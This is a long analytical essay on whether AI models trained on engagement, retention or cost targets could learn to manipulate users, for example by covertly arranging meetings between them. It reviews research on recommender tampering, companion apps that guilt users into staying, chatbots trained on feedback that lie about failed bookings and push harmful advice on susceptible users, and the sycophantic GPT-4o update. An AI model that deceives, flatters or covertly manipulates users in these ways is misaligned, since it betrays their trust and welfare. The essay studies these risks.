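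[f(x, m + r) − f(x, m)] + [f(y, n + r) − f(y, n)]

The first bracket is the increase in the visitor's chance of staying, and the second is the increase in the candidate's. For a longer list of recommendations, the full formula adds up all the candidates' gains and gives less weight to positions lower on the screen, which users are less likely to look at.

The earlier example of Carla and Dev counted only the candidates' gains. Suppose the visitor, like Dev, has no matches, and that a first match would raise either one's chance of staying from 40 to 60 per cent. Showing her Carla, with whom she would match half the time, adds ten percentage points to the visitor's chance of staying and half a point to Carla's. Showing her Dev, with whom she would match 30 per cent of the time, adds six points for each of them. The app still shows Dev, because the total gain is 12 points rather than 10.5, but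 the margin is narrower than before.

Finding the exact best list would take too much computing on a large platform, so the researchers use an approximation that scores each candidate separately. In a simulation with 2,000 invented users, this approximation retained more people than an algorithm that maximises matches, but produced about 70 per cent as many matches. Maximising matches retained hardly more people than choosing candidates at random.

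The researchers then built a simulation from the records of a Japanese dating platform with millions of registered users. They selected 1,000 men and 1,000 women who were relatively active, and estimated the missing results for pairs who had never interacted. They used another 60,000 records, with log-ins from February and March 2025, to estimate how the number of matches people received related to whether they logged in again the following month. The retention algorithm again kept the most users. Maximising matches came closer this time and kept more users than the methods that spread exposure more evenly, because so few pairs would match that the more even lists mostly produced no matches.

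Both results come from simulations, so we don't know whether real users would respond the same way. If they do, a retention target could be good for neglected users like Dev.

A match is a mutual like, which may never lead to a conversation, let alone a relationship. A user who deleted the app because he had met a partner would count as lost, just like one who had given up. The algorithm cannot prevent this by withholding compatible partners, because it predicts retention only from the number of matches and some general facts about the user. If developers added predictions about which couples would last, the same target could reward keeping those couples apart.

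The formula also gives equal weight to both people, which a business may not want. Kishimoto and colleagues observe that men are often the paying users on dating platforms and that keeping them may matter more to the company. If Ana pays for her assistant and Ben uses the free version, a target based on paying customers would include the meeting's effect on Ana's subscription but not its effect on Ben.

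### When a lonely user costs too much

Long conversations are expensive for an AI assistant's operator, unlike for a dating app's. An operator that charges a flat monthly fee earns the same from Ana whether she sends ten messages or ten thousand. But it pays for the computing behind every reply, so it might prefer her to spend her evenings with Ben rather than with the assistant.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ana pays $20 a month and her conversations cost $25 in computing, so the operator loses $5. If she finds a human partner, she talks to the AI less and her computing cost falls to $5. Suppose 30 per cent of users in her position then cancel. The operator's expected profit becomes 0.7 × ($20 − $5) = $10.50 a month, $15.50 more than before. A target that rewards profit or low costs would favour finding her a partner.

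The cancellations make little difference to this argument, because even if every such user cancelled, the operator would go from losing $5 a month on Ana to losing nothing. Her cost while she is single matters much more. If her conversations cost $8 a month, the operator already makes $12 from her and would expect only $10.50 after she met Ben, so a profit target would favour leaving her single. With the other numbers unchanged, the two outcomes are equally profitable when her conversations cost $9.50 a month.

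Some subscribers seem to cost more than they pay. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimates that OpenAI starts to lose money on ChatGPT Plus when a subscriber uses more than 11.4 per cent of the allowance, and that Anthropic breaks even on Claude Pro at 20 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a January 2025 post quoted by Cooper that the company was losing money on its $200-a-month plan because people used it more than expected.

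It is less clear that a lonely person could run up such a bill by chatting. According to TechSpot, SemiAnalysis used up the allowances on long programming and agent tasks, and valued the usage at the standard prices for developers. Those prices may be well above what the computing costs the companies, and an evening of conversation needs much less computing than an evening of automated programming. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) puts Anthropic's margin for 2025 at about 40 per cent, despite higher running costs than the company had expected. A company with a healthy overall margin can still lose money on its heaviest users, but the cost argument applies only to those users.

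The fall from $25 to $5 is also a guess. Ana might ask the assistant to recommend restaurants, help her write to Ben and analyse his reply at length. If her computing cost rose to $30 and 30 per cent of users still cancelled, the operator would expect to lose $7 a month on her, compared with $5 when she was single.

Even if Ana's romance with Ben would save the operator money, the operator has much easier ways to save it. TechRadar's *'I'm already down 25% in seven minutes!'* describes ChatGPT Plus subscribers finding out how quickly they could use up their new limits. A limit that held Ana's computing cost to $10 would earn the operator $10 a month if she stayed, nearly as much as the romance would, and it would take effect immediately. The operator could also raise her price or give her a cheaper model.

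Matchmaking would have to be very cheap to compete with this. In the invented scheme from the previous section, 10,000 attempted pairs produced one couple. If that couple includes one heavy user like Ana, and her relationship saves the operator $15.50 a month for a year, the total saving is $186, which covers less than two cents of computing per attempted pair. Adding a remark about a bookshop to a conversation already under way might cost less than that, but searching months of chats to decide who should hear it might cost more.

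A target that counted only computing costs, not subscription revenue, would give the assistant even less reason to look for Ben in particular, because dull answers would also make Ana talk less and the assistant could start giving them immediately.

### Which way the targets push Ana and Ben

Ana's assistant does much more than introduce people, so she might still use it for her work and her tax return if she is happy with Ben. These other uses make her more likely to return whatever happens with him, but that alone does not make a good match better for engagement than a mediocre one. If they add the same amount to the return curve at every match quality, the curve still peaks at 0.5.

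The peak moves if a better match gives her another reason to come back, such as trust in the assistant that introduced her to Ben. Suppose this trust adds 0.3u to the original curve, so that she still returns with probability 0.3 after a perfect match. The match quality that makes her most likely to return then rises from 0.5 to 0.65. If trust adds u instead, she always returns after a perfect match, and the engagement target favours the match that is best for her.

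In the unasked version of the bookshop story, Ana doesn't know that the assistant had anything to do with Ben, so she has no reason to trust it more. Competition doesn't help either. A dating site has to make good matches because users who get poor ones go to a rival, but Ana can't leave a matchmaker she doesn't know she has. A secret matchmaker therefore lacks two of the pressures that would otherwise make an engagement target favour good matches.

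Some people use an assistant mainly because they are lonely, and for them a human partner competes with the product. If Ana is one of them and the assistant's target is minutes of conversation, it has an incentive to keep her away from the bookshop. If the target is to lower the same operator's computing bill, the assistant might have an incentive to send her there, since she would use it less if she met someone.

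| Target | Favours bringing them together when | Favours keeping them apart when | Agrees with their interests when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent or return visits | A disappointing match would send them back to the service | A partner would replace the conversations, or the match looks likely to last | Both want to meet, and a good match makes them trust and use the service more |
| Retention | Lack of matches would make them leave | Finding a partner would make them cancel | They want introductions and have been getting too few |
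| Low computing cost | A partner would make them talk to the assistant less | A relationship would give them more to ask about | They want a partner and the relationship is good for them |
| Profit from a flat fee | They cost more than they pay, or would keep paying while using it less | They are cheap to serve and likely to cancel | They want a partner, and a good match is also the most profitable outcome |

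An operator would probably combine several of these targets, and their effects may cancel out. Together, they most favour staging a meeting when the user pays a flat fee, is expensive to serve and is likely to keep her subscription after finding someone. The operator's ideal customer then pays every month and rarely uses the service. Ana would fit that description if she were out with Ben most evenings, but she would fit it equally well if she joined a choir. Training may not lead a system to discover either solution, because an incentive can exist for years without any system learning to act on it.

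## What happens when systems are trained on these signals?

Researchers have trained recommender systems and chatbots on clicks, ratings and return visits, and several of those systems learned to influence their users in ways nobody had asked for. Most of this evidence comes from simulations designed to reward influence, but it is still the best available guide to whether Ana's assistant would act on the incentives its operator's targets create.

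### When a learner acts on an incentive

A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve by learning what its readers like or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for cases where an algorithm changes the data it will later receive. They call an incentive "hidden" when a learner behaves as though it did not exist. This is almost the reverse of a hidden goal, which does shape behaviour.

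To find out what makes a system act on such an incentive, the researchers built a very small test. An agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect, playing against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0 points per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the learning algorithm to count only the current round, so it should learn to defect. If it cooperates, it is giving up immediate reward for later reward, which the researchers wanted to rule out.

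The basic algorithm defected, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner side by side and regularly overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The reward stayed the same, but with large populations the agents often cooperated. A copy that had been cooperating for a while was already receiving the benefits when the method compared scores, so the method kept and duplicated it.

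Even without a population, Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each available action, kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three runs out of five. This is probably because an agent that cooperates now has usually just cooperated, so cooperation coincides with higher rewards.

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy in which they moved each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another learner received the later rewards from its actions. This removed most of the cooperation in the small tests but did not work well in a simulated news service. There, population-based training made predictions more accurate and also sped up changes in readers' interests and in the mix of readers. Some change was certain because, in this simulation, showing people an article always increased their interest in its topic. The extra change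 appeared only in learners with accuracy above 60 per cent, so a less accurate system could pass a test that a more accurate one would fail.

### Making users easier to please

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) tested Q-learning on a longer task in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. The system shows each simulated user 30 articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point for every click. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on any other. Articles from the opposing side make these users more partisan, an effect that some research has found in real social media users. Their chance of clicking on articles from their own side then rises, up to a maximum of 75 per cent.

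Showing this user only left-wing articles would produce 12 clicks on average. Suppose eight right-wing articles were enough to push the user to the maximum. Showing those eight first, then 22 left-wing articles, would produce 0.8 + 16.5 = 17.3 clicks.

The system learned a strategy of this kind. It used roughly the first quarter of the articles to find out which side the user was on. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles for the second quarter and mostly left-wing articles for the rest of the session. It did the reverse for right-wing users and gave centrists what they already liked, because their preferences did not respond to the articles they were shown. The system treated types of user that were not in its training the same way.

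A much cruder policy got about as many clicks by recommending ten articles at random and then sticking with whichever source had done best. Tampering was therefore barely worthwhile in this simulation, yet training produced it every time. The comparison is imperfect because about a third of the crude policy's random articles also came from the opposing side.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, worked on measuring and discouraging such changes. An ordinary engagement score depends on what the user likes at the time, so a system that completely replaced someone's tastes could still score well. The researchers added two more scores. One uses the preferences that the user had at the start, and the other uses the preferences that the user would have developed with random recommendations, as a rough stand-in for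 having no recommender at all. They tested four systems on simulated users:

| System | Score by current preferences (engagement) | Score by original preferences | Score by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises engagement with the next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximises the sum of all three scores for the next choice only | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
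| Maximises the sum of all three scores over the long term | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The system that maximised long-term engagement did so with items that its users would originally have found worthless. Adding the other two scores to its reward largely fixed this but reduced engagement by 30 per cent. The paper describes that reduction as slight, but a company that depends on engagement might disagree, since even the two systems that considered only the next choice achieved more engagement than the modified system.

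In practice, a company would have to estimate people's preferences from their past choices. When the researchers did this, the penalised long-term system still came out ahead, but the estimates overstated the unpenalised system's total, in one case putting it at about twice the true figure. The researchers had also chosen a setting that rewarded manipulation, and they warn that not every real setting will.

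A penalty like this would discourage Ana's assistant from spending weeks praising men who are good with their hands so that Ben would match her description. It could also penalise harmless changes in her tastes, such as an interest in valves after she falls in love with a man who repairs radios. It would not discourage an introduction that left her tastes unchanged. To do that, the operator would need to penalise changes in whom she meets, perhaps by estimating whom she would have met if the assistant had suggested places at random.

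### Choosing who is linked to whom

*Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) comes closer to matchmaking, because its simulated recommender chooses people's contacts. Each user is a cooperator or a defector and plays a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. Users tend to copy neighbours who are doing well. A user linked to a defector can try to drop that link, and the recommender then picks a new neighbour. Carvalho trained some recommenders to maximise the number of cooperators at the end and others to maximise the number of links replaced, which represents engagement.

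A user surrounded by cooperators never asks for anyone new, so a recommender can sustain engagement only if some users defect. Engagement recommenders left few cooperators in networks of 10, 100 and 500 users, but in a network of 30, about half the users were still cooperating at the end under the best engagement policy. The same logic applies in the model of a dating site that loses its perfectly matched users. In the slot-machine experiment, real players also did worse under an engagement target.

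Carvalho then let recommenders compete in a network of 1,000 users. Training on a network that large would have taken too much computation, so Carvalho used simple rules instead. One rule always suggested cooperators, and another suggested people at random to stand in for an engagement maximiser. When the random rule ran alone, 6 per cent of users ended up as cooperators. When a tenth of users started with the cooperative rule instead, it spread to more than half the network, and 47 per cent ended up as cooperators. Users could switch because they could compare their recommender with their neighbours', which Ana cannot do if she does not know she is being matched.

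The simulated users are points in a graph with a single trait, and the simulation doesn't model falling in love. Carvalho acknowledges that users in the main experiment also can't stop using recommendations altogether. The result shows that a system can learn to control who is linked to whom, and that an engagement reward can make it do this badly. It provides little evidence of how often a commercial system would do the same.

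### Companion chatbots and long conversations

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), its researchers Irvine, Boubert and colleagues tested an engagement target on real customers. They left the chatbot itself unchanged and had it write four possible replies to each message. A second, much smaller model estimated how engaging each reply was, and the app sent the highest-scoring one. The second model had learned from millions of past replies, labelled by whether the user kept writing afterwards or pressed the button for a different answer.

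This simple filter made conversations up to 70 per cent longer. The company also compared three versions of it over 30 days, each with its own group of new users:

| What the second model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

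The version that lengthened conversations the most was also the least effective at retaining users. Ana's assistant may therefore turn out differently depending on whether its operator rewards it for long chats or for keeping her as a customer.

The test did not measure whether users were better off or what sort of reply the filter favoured. The paper still has an "X" in place of a few results, though the main figures are complete. In the later experiments, the second model processed only about the last 200 words of the conversation and predicted what the user would do over the next message or two. It therefore could not learn a plan that takes weeks, and it had no information about any other user.

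Companion apps have also tried to stop people leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested six apps with a GPT model playing the user. After a short exchange, the model sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six types. Some implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, some pressed the user with questions, and others carried on as though the user had not said goodbye.

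These replies would serve a goal of increasing engagement, but classifying them can't show what produced them. The developers might have trained the chatbots to prolong conversations or instructed them to do so. The chatbots might also have learned to reply this way from fiction, in which lovers often beg each other to stay. Chai's researchers had trained their chatbot on novels because ordinary conversations made it dull.

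### Singling out susceptible users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that feedback can teach a chatbot to manipulate people. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta language model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave ratings equivalent to a thumbs up or thumbs down. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

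In one setting, the chatbot had to book a flight or something similar with a tool that returned an error. The simulated users could not see what the tool had done, and they tended to give bad ratings when they were told about the error. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through, or to cast doubt on whether they should travel at all.

Another setting is closer to the bookshop, because the model's reward depended on what people did outside the chat. A user who was unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, asked the chatbot for advice and then decided. In this simulation, those who went ahead had a good time and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the dangers, and many more users went ahead. Ana's evening could affect her assistant's reward in the same way if she enjoys herself, comes back in a good mood and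 gives the next answer a thumbs-up. The researchers concede that their version is unrealistic, because they made the harmful choice turn out well.

The researchers also tested whether the model would learn to treat people differently. In conversations resembling therapy, only 2 per cent of users gave good ratings to replies that encouraged a harmful habit. Background notes hinted at each user's character, for example that someone was gullible and dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged the harmful habit in the susceptible users and gave the other 98 per cent appropriate advice. It did this even when the notes gave other clues instead of describing those users as gullible. On standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language, the model scored about the same as before training.

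When the researchers let this kind of model write private notes before answering, the notes almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. The notes don't settle whether the model intended to manipulate the user, because they may not reflect what produced the answer.

Adding safety examples did little to prevent the behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another AI to filter out harmful conversations before training worked better, but it backfired in the booking task. The model stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to talk users out of making one, which the filter was worse at detecting.

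The users in all these experiments were language models, and the conversations that counted for training lasted only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten exchanges, training became unstable and produced no significant increase in harm. The harmful behaviour seen with the Llama model also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which was about three times its size.

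### The April 2025 update to ChatGPT

A milder version of this problem reached the public in late April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April, three days after the rollout. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

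OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It had earlier explained, as quoted on its user forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI says each change may have contributed. The episode therefore supports the simulations but does not show how much the ratings mattered.

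How OpenAI came to release the update may be more relevant to Ana. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the launch process had no test for sycophancy, the other evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update based on those results and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI says it compares usage patterns, among other things, in such trials. Return visits can therefore influence which version of a model the public gets, even if they aren't part of the training reward. This resembles the population-based training that made agents invest in their own future. The assistant might earn its reward one reply at a time, while the choice between versions favours the version that keeps people longest. The resemblance is loose because selection in a company is much weaker.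 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, whereas the unintended cooperation was most common with large populations and frequent comparisons.

### Attachment without any benefit

Engagement training might make an assistant warmer and keener on friendship. To study how those traits affect users, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran two randomised trials with a total of 3,532 people, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In the larger trial, 2,026 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers had adjusted the model's internal activations to produce five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Participants in the other trial had only one conversation.

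After the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had fallen to 4 points. But sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, and it was about 6 points higher on average with the warmer versions. Nearly a quarter of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 20 people given a warmer version rather than a colder one. The warmer versions produced no detectable improvement in emotional health, loneliness or social connection.

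Ratings from first conversations would therefore favour a warm assistant more than people's later opinions justify. Return visits might continue to favour it after the pleasure had faded, but the trial does not show who would have come back unprompted, because participants had agreed to a schedule. It also does not show that engagement training produces warmth, because the researchers added the warmth themselves.

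Participants in the trial also reported how much they relied on the AI, including whether they acted on its advice, which a secret matchmaker would need them to do. The warmer versions raised this reliance by less than 3 points, while talking about personal matters instead of politics raised it by almost 9. Ana has been describing her ideal partner for weeks, so the subject of her conversations may do more than the assistant's warmth to make her take its suggestions.

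### Could training discover Ben?

None of these experiments shows a system learning to arrange a relationship between two real people. The recommender chose contacts for simulated users, and the chatbots influenced the person they were talking to. To stage the bookshop meeting, Ana's assistant would have to learn that something it says to Ben can change what Ana does days later.

An assistant would learn this very slowly by trial and error. Suppose half of all users return within a week, and that meeting a partner raises the figure to 80 per cent. If one attempted pair in 10,000 becomes a couple, as in the earlier invented example, staging meetings raises the average return rate by 0.003 percentage points. By the usual formula for comparing two groups, a researcher would need about 4 billion users in each group to detect this difference reliably. If a pleasant evening in a bookshop raised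 the return rate by one percentage point, about 40,000 users in each group would be enough. The assistant would therefore probably learn to recommend good bookshops long before it learned anything about couples.

A language model does not have to learn everything by trial and error, though, because it has been trained on a great deal of writing about loneliness, romance and matchmaking. If training on simpler tasks gave it a general tendency to do whatever brings people back, it might apply that tendency to introducing people, even if it had never done so before. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned on one topic consistently carried over to related topics, and often to different kinds of task. They did not test whether it could carry over to coordinating two people in separate conversations.

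An operator could also make the discovery much easier without meaning to, through the system's memory or its reward. A memory shared across users would let the system connect Ana's description with Ben's radios, which it cannot do if it keeps each user's chats separate. The retention formula for dating platforms adds up the gains from both people in a match, so a system trained on it is rewarded for an introduction's effect on each of them. If the operator of a general assistant added an introductions feature and rewarded it in the same way, training would no longer have to find the connection between Ana and Ben by chance.

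## When would this count as a hidden goal?

If Ana and Ben end up at the same till, at least four explanations fit what the assistant did, and only some involve a hidden goal. The explanations differ in what the assistant would do if circumstances changed, and most attempts to define goals and intentions rely on such differences.

### Four explanations of one Thursday

The assistant may be following an instruction that users never see. The operator might have told it to encourage heavy users to go out and meet people, and the bookshop was its way of complying.

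The system may instead be acting out of habit. Training rewarded it for mentioning nearby shops to people who sound bored in the evening, so it did this with Ana and, separately, with Ben. In that case, nothing inside the system represents a couple or even a return visit.

The assistant may have a learned goal, such as keeping Ana engaged, and be using Ben to achieve it. It would then choose the shop and the hour because they put her next to Ben, who will give her something to talk about.

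The AI may instead be playing out a romantic story. Ana has spent weeks describing a man who repairs radios, and in fiction a man described like that usually appears. A language model might add the meeting as the obvious next scene, which may be what happened when ChatGPT sent Micky Small to a beach at sunset. This explains the message to Ana better than the message to Ben, who has only asked about radios, a poet and a birthday party.

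Each explanation predicts different behaviour when something changes, provided that the assistant has information about the change:

| What changes | Instruction | Habit | Learned goal | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator deletes the instruction | Stops | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| A friend has already invited both to dinner | Depends on the wording | Continues | Stops, because they will meet anyway | May use the dinner as the next scene |
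| People who find partners start to cancel | Continues | Continues until retraining | Switches to keeping them apart | Continues |
| Ana stops mentioning her imagined partner | Continues | Continues if she still sounds bored | Continues if a partner would still bring her back | Probably stops |

The explanations can overlap. A capable model may plan carefully to carry out an operator's instruction, in which case its goal came from the operator. Training can also affect which character a model plays. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that versions of OpenAI's o3-mini rewarded for incorrect advice mentioned characters such as "AntiGPT" in their written reasoning much more often than versions rewarded for correct advice. A reward for return visits might similarly make an assistant more likely to play a matchmaker.

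Training a model to play a character may change it less than other kinds of training do. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examines the direction in a model's internal activity that separates true statements from false ones. Role-play training hardly changed this direction (its cosine similarity with the original was about 0.97, where 1 means no change). The direction changed much more (similarity of about 0.58) in models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training on bad examples.

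### Treating the assistant as if it wanted something

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave an influential account of when a system has goals, based on how we predict its behaviour. A cook who leaves a pot on the burner relies on physics. Someone who sets an alarm clock relies on its design, and needn't know whether it runs on a spring or a battery. With a chess computer, it is easier to work out what a rational player in its position ought to believe and want, then expect it to act accordingly. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. He argues that anything whose behaviour can be predicted this way, reliably and in abundance, really does have beliefs and desires, "whatever its innards" (*Precis of the intentional stance*, 1988).

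For Ana's assistant, we would assume that it wants her to come back and believes what the two chats contain. We would then predict that it picks an evening when she and Ben are both free, and tries again the next week if his train is late. If such predictions kept coming true, Dennett would say the assistant has that goal. If it kept recommending the shop after Ben had moved to another city, we could predict its behavior better from a habit of recommending the shop than from the goal.

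Dennett also applies the stance to thermostats, and quotes an electrician who said that lightning wants to find the best way to ground. A system can therefore pass this test without being very sophisticated. Language models raise a further difficulty, which *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) illustrates with a dog near unattended food. We are fairly sure what the dog wants, so we can infer what it believes from its behaviour, but we are unsure what a language model wants or believes. If an assistant sends Ana to the shop at six, it might want her to meet Ben and believe he will be there, or it might want her to find her book and have no beliefs about Ben.

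### Tracing a path to the reward

A more technical approach starts from the reward. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and separate symbols mark the system's decisions and its reward. A simple diagram for the bookshop would be:

messages to Ana and Ben → both visit the shop → they meet → Ana returns to the app

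The assistant has an "instrumental control incentive" on the meeting if it can change its expected reward through its effect on the meeting. The researchers prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the meeting, to the reward. The bookshop diagram has such a path.

Suppose the meeting also leads Ben to leave his wife. If his marriage has no effect on whether Ana returns, it doesn't affect the reward, so the assistant has no incentive to end it, though the marriage might still end every time. If the operator added Ben's return visits to the reward, and divorced men used the app more, the marriage would affect the reward too, and the assistant would have an incentive to end it.

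Everitt and colleagues suggest removing unwanted paths by changing the reward. A news recommender could earn points for the clicks predicted for each post by a separate model trained on the user's original preferences. It would then gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. Similarly, Ana's assistant could earn points based on an advance prediction of how useful she would find each suggestion. This works only if the prediction leaves out how meeting Ben would affect her.

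The diagrams don't show how strong an incentive is. A meeting scheme that raises the average return rate by 0.003 percentage points, as in the earlier example, has the same arrows as one that doubles the rate. Someone also has to know the causes and effects to draw the diagrams. Even then, a strong incentive does not establish that the assistant acts on it, and recommenders can have hidden incentives but behave as though they did not.

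### Did the assistant intend the meeting?

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that we can apply in full to Ana and Ben. Roughly, a system intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for it if guaranteed to produce the same outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she wouldn't water them, so she intends their growth.

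Suppose the assistant makes a single choice between sending both Ana and Ben to the bookshop and recommending a film to each of them. Its reward is 1 if Ana returns within a week and 0 if she doesn't. She returns half the time after a film and 80 per cent of the time after meeting Ben. The shop itself doesn't affect whether she returns, so she also returns half the time if they don't meet. The bookshop messages lead to a meeting one time in ten, which is optimistic. The bookshop plan then has an expected reward of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53, compared with 0.50 for the films.

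Now imagine that the assistant recommends films, but Ana meets Ben anyway in exactly those cases where the bookshop plan would have brought them together, perhaps through a friend. The films then also have an expected reward of 0.53. This satisfies the condition in the definition:

expected reward (bookshop) ≤ expected reward (films, with the meeting fixed)

The definition also requires that no smaller set of fixed outcomes would be enough. Fixing nothing leaves the films at 0.50, so the assistant intended the meeting. It intended both visits too, because if Ana and Ben were certain to go to the shop anyway, it could recommend films and lose nothing. Ben's trip is a necessary step in the plan, and in that precise sense the assistant used him as a means.

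The same messages would reflect a different intention if the numbers were different. Suppose Ana's chance of returning rises to 53 per cent after any visit to a nice bookshop, whether or not she meets anyone there. Guaranteeing the meeting would then leave the films at 0.50, so the assistant did not intend the meeting. It intended only Ana's visit and must have had a separate reason for writing to Ben.

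The assistant may also have both reasons. Suppose Ana's visit adds three percentage points and the chance of a meeting adds another three, for a total of 56 per cent, while a film gives 51. Fixing either the visit or the meeting alone raises the film option to only 54 per cent, but fixing both raises it to 57, which is more than 56. Ward and colleagues refined their definition for such cases. Under the refined definition, the assistant intended both outcomes even though neither would have been a sufficient reason.

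The assistant did not intend to end Ben's marriage under any of these numbers, because guaranteeing the divorce would not make the films more attractive. That holds even if the assistant could predict the divorce with near certainty. Ward and colleagues note that lawyers also use a broader notion, indirect intent, which covers almost certain side effects.

Whether this counts as a hidden goal also depends on what information the system has. In an example from the philosophical literature, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead but did not kill him intentionally. Similarly, an assistant that keeps each chat separate might cause Ana to meet Ben, and earn a reward for it, without intending to.

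Outsiders rarely know a system's reward or what it has learned about the world, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their definition. They check whether the system changes what it does when an outcome is already guaranteed. When a user asked GPT-4 whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack, it told the user to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By this definition, GPT-4 had intended to get help to the user.

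The behavioural version of the definition can give the wrong answer when the added sentence changes more than the outcome. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user claimed to already know how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. More likely, the claim made the request look more dangerous. If we told Ana's assistant that she already knew Ben, it might stop suggesting the bookshop because it no longer needed to introduce them, or because mentioning places he visits now looked like a breach of his privacy.

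### Adapting to a change, and predicting from a goal

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. In the paper's example, a rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but the fit is accidental because the rock would not adjust if the pipe were wider.

A thermostat alone fails this test, because it would keep switching at the same temperatures if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Kenton and colleagues treat most systems trained by trial and error the same way, because the finished policy is frozen and only retraining would change it.

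This is a good description of an assistant with a habit. If finding a partner made users cancel, the assistant would keep sending people to the shop until the next round of training discouraged it. The operator's process of training and releasing models would be adapting to keep Ana as a user, but the assistant that talks to her would not. The distinction is less clear for today's language models, since they can also adapt within a conversation. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 already did this well enough for their definition to apply approximately.

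MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify Dennett's idea in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They calculate how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a certain goal, with whatever level of competence fits best, than by assuming it chooses at random. In their example, a mouse can go left or right and heads towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best goal-based prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for the prediction that the mouse chooses at random. The difference gives the mouse a score of 0.19. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69.

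We could score an assistant that offers Ana one of two evenings out each week, only one of which Ben will attend. If it picks Ben's evening eight times in ten, it scores 0.19 per choice, the same as the mouse. Its choices over the ten weeks would be about seven times as likely under the goal as under a coin toss. An assistant that avoided Ben every time would score the full 0.69, because the basic measure treats reliably avoiding him as equally good evidence of a goal as reliably choosing his evening.

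MacDermott and colleagues also prove a result that matters for Ben. If the assistant can affect Ana's return only through the meeting, it will score at least as high for pursuing the meeting as for pursuing her return. An observer could easily conclude that its ultimate goal is to make couples, when it makes them only to get a subscription.

The score depends on what the researchers record. If they leave out Ben's whereabouts, an assistant that pursues him may look aimless. If they include a system's own text, any system that always responds the same way gets the maximum score for the trivial goal of producing that text. The researchers also need to try out different policies in the system's environment, so they can't calculate the score from records of past behaviour alone.

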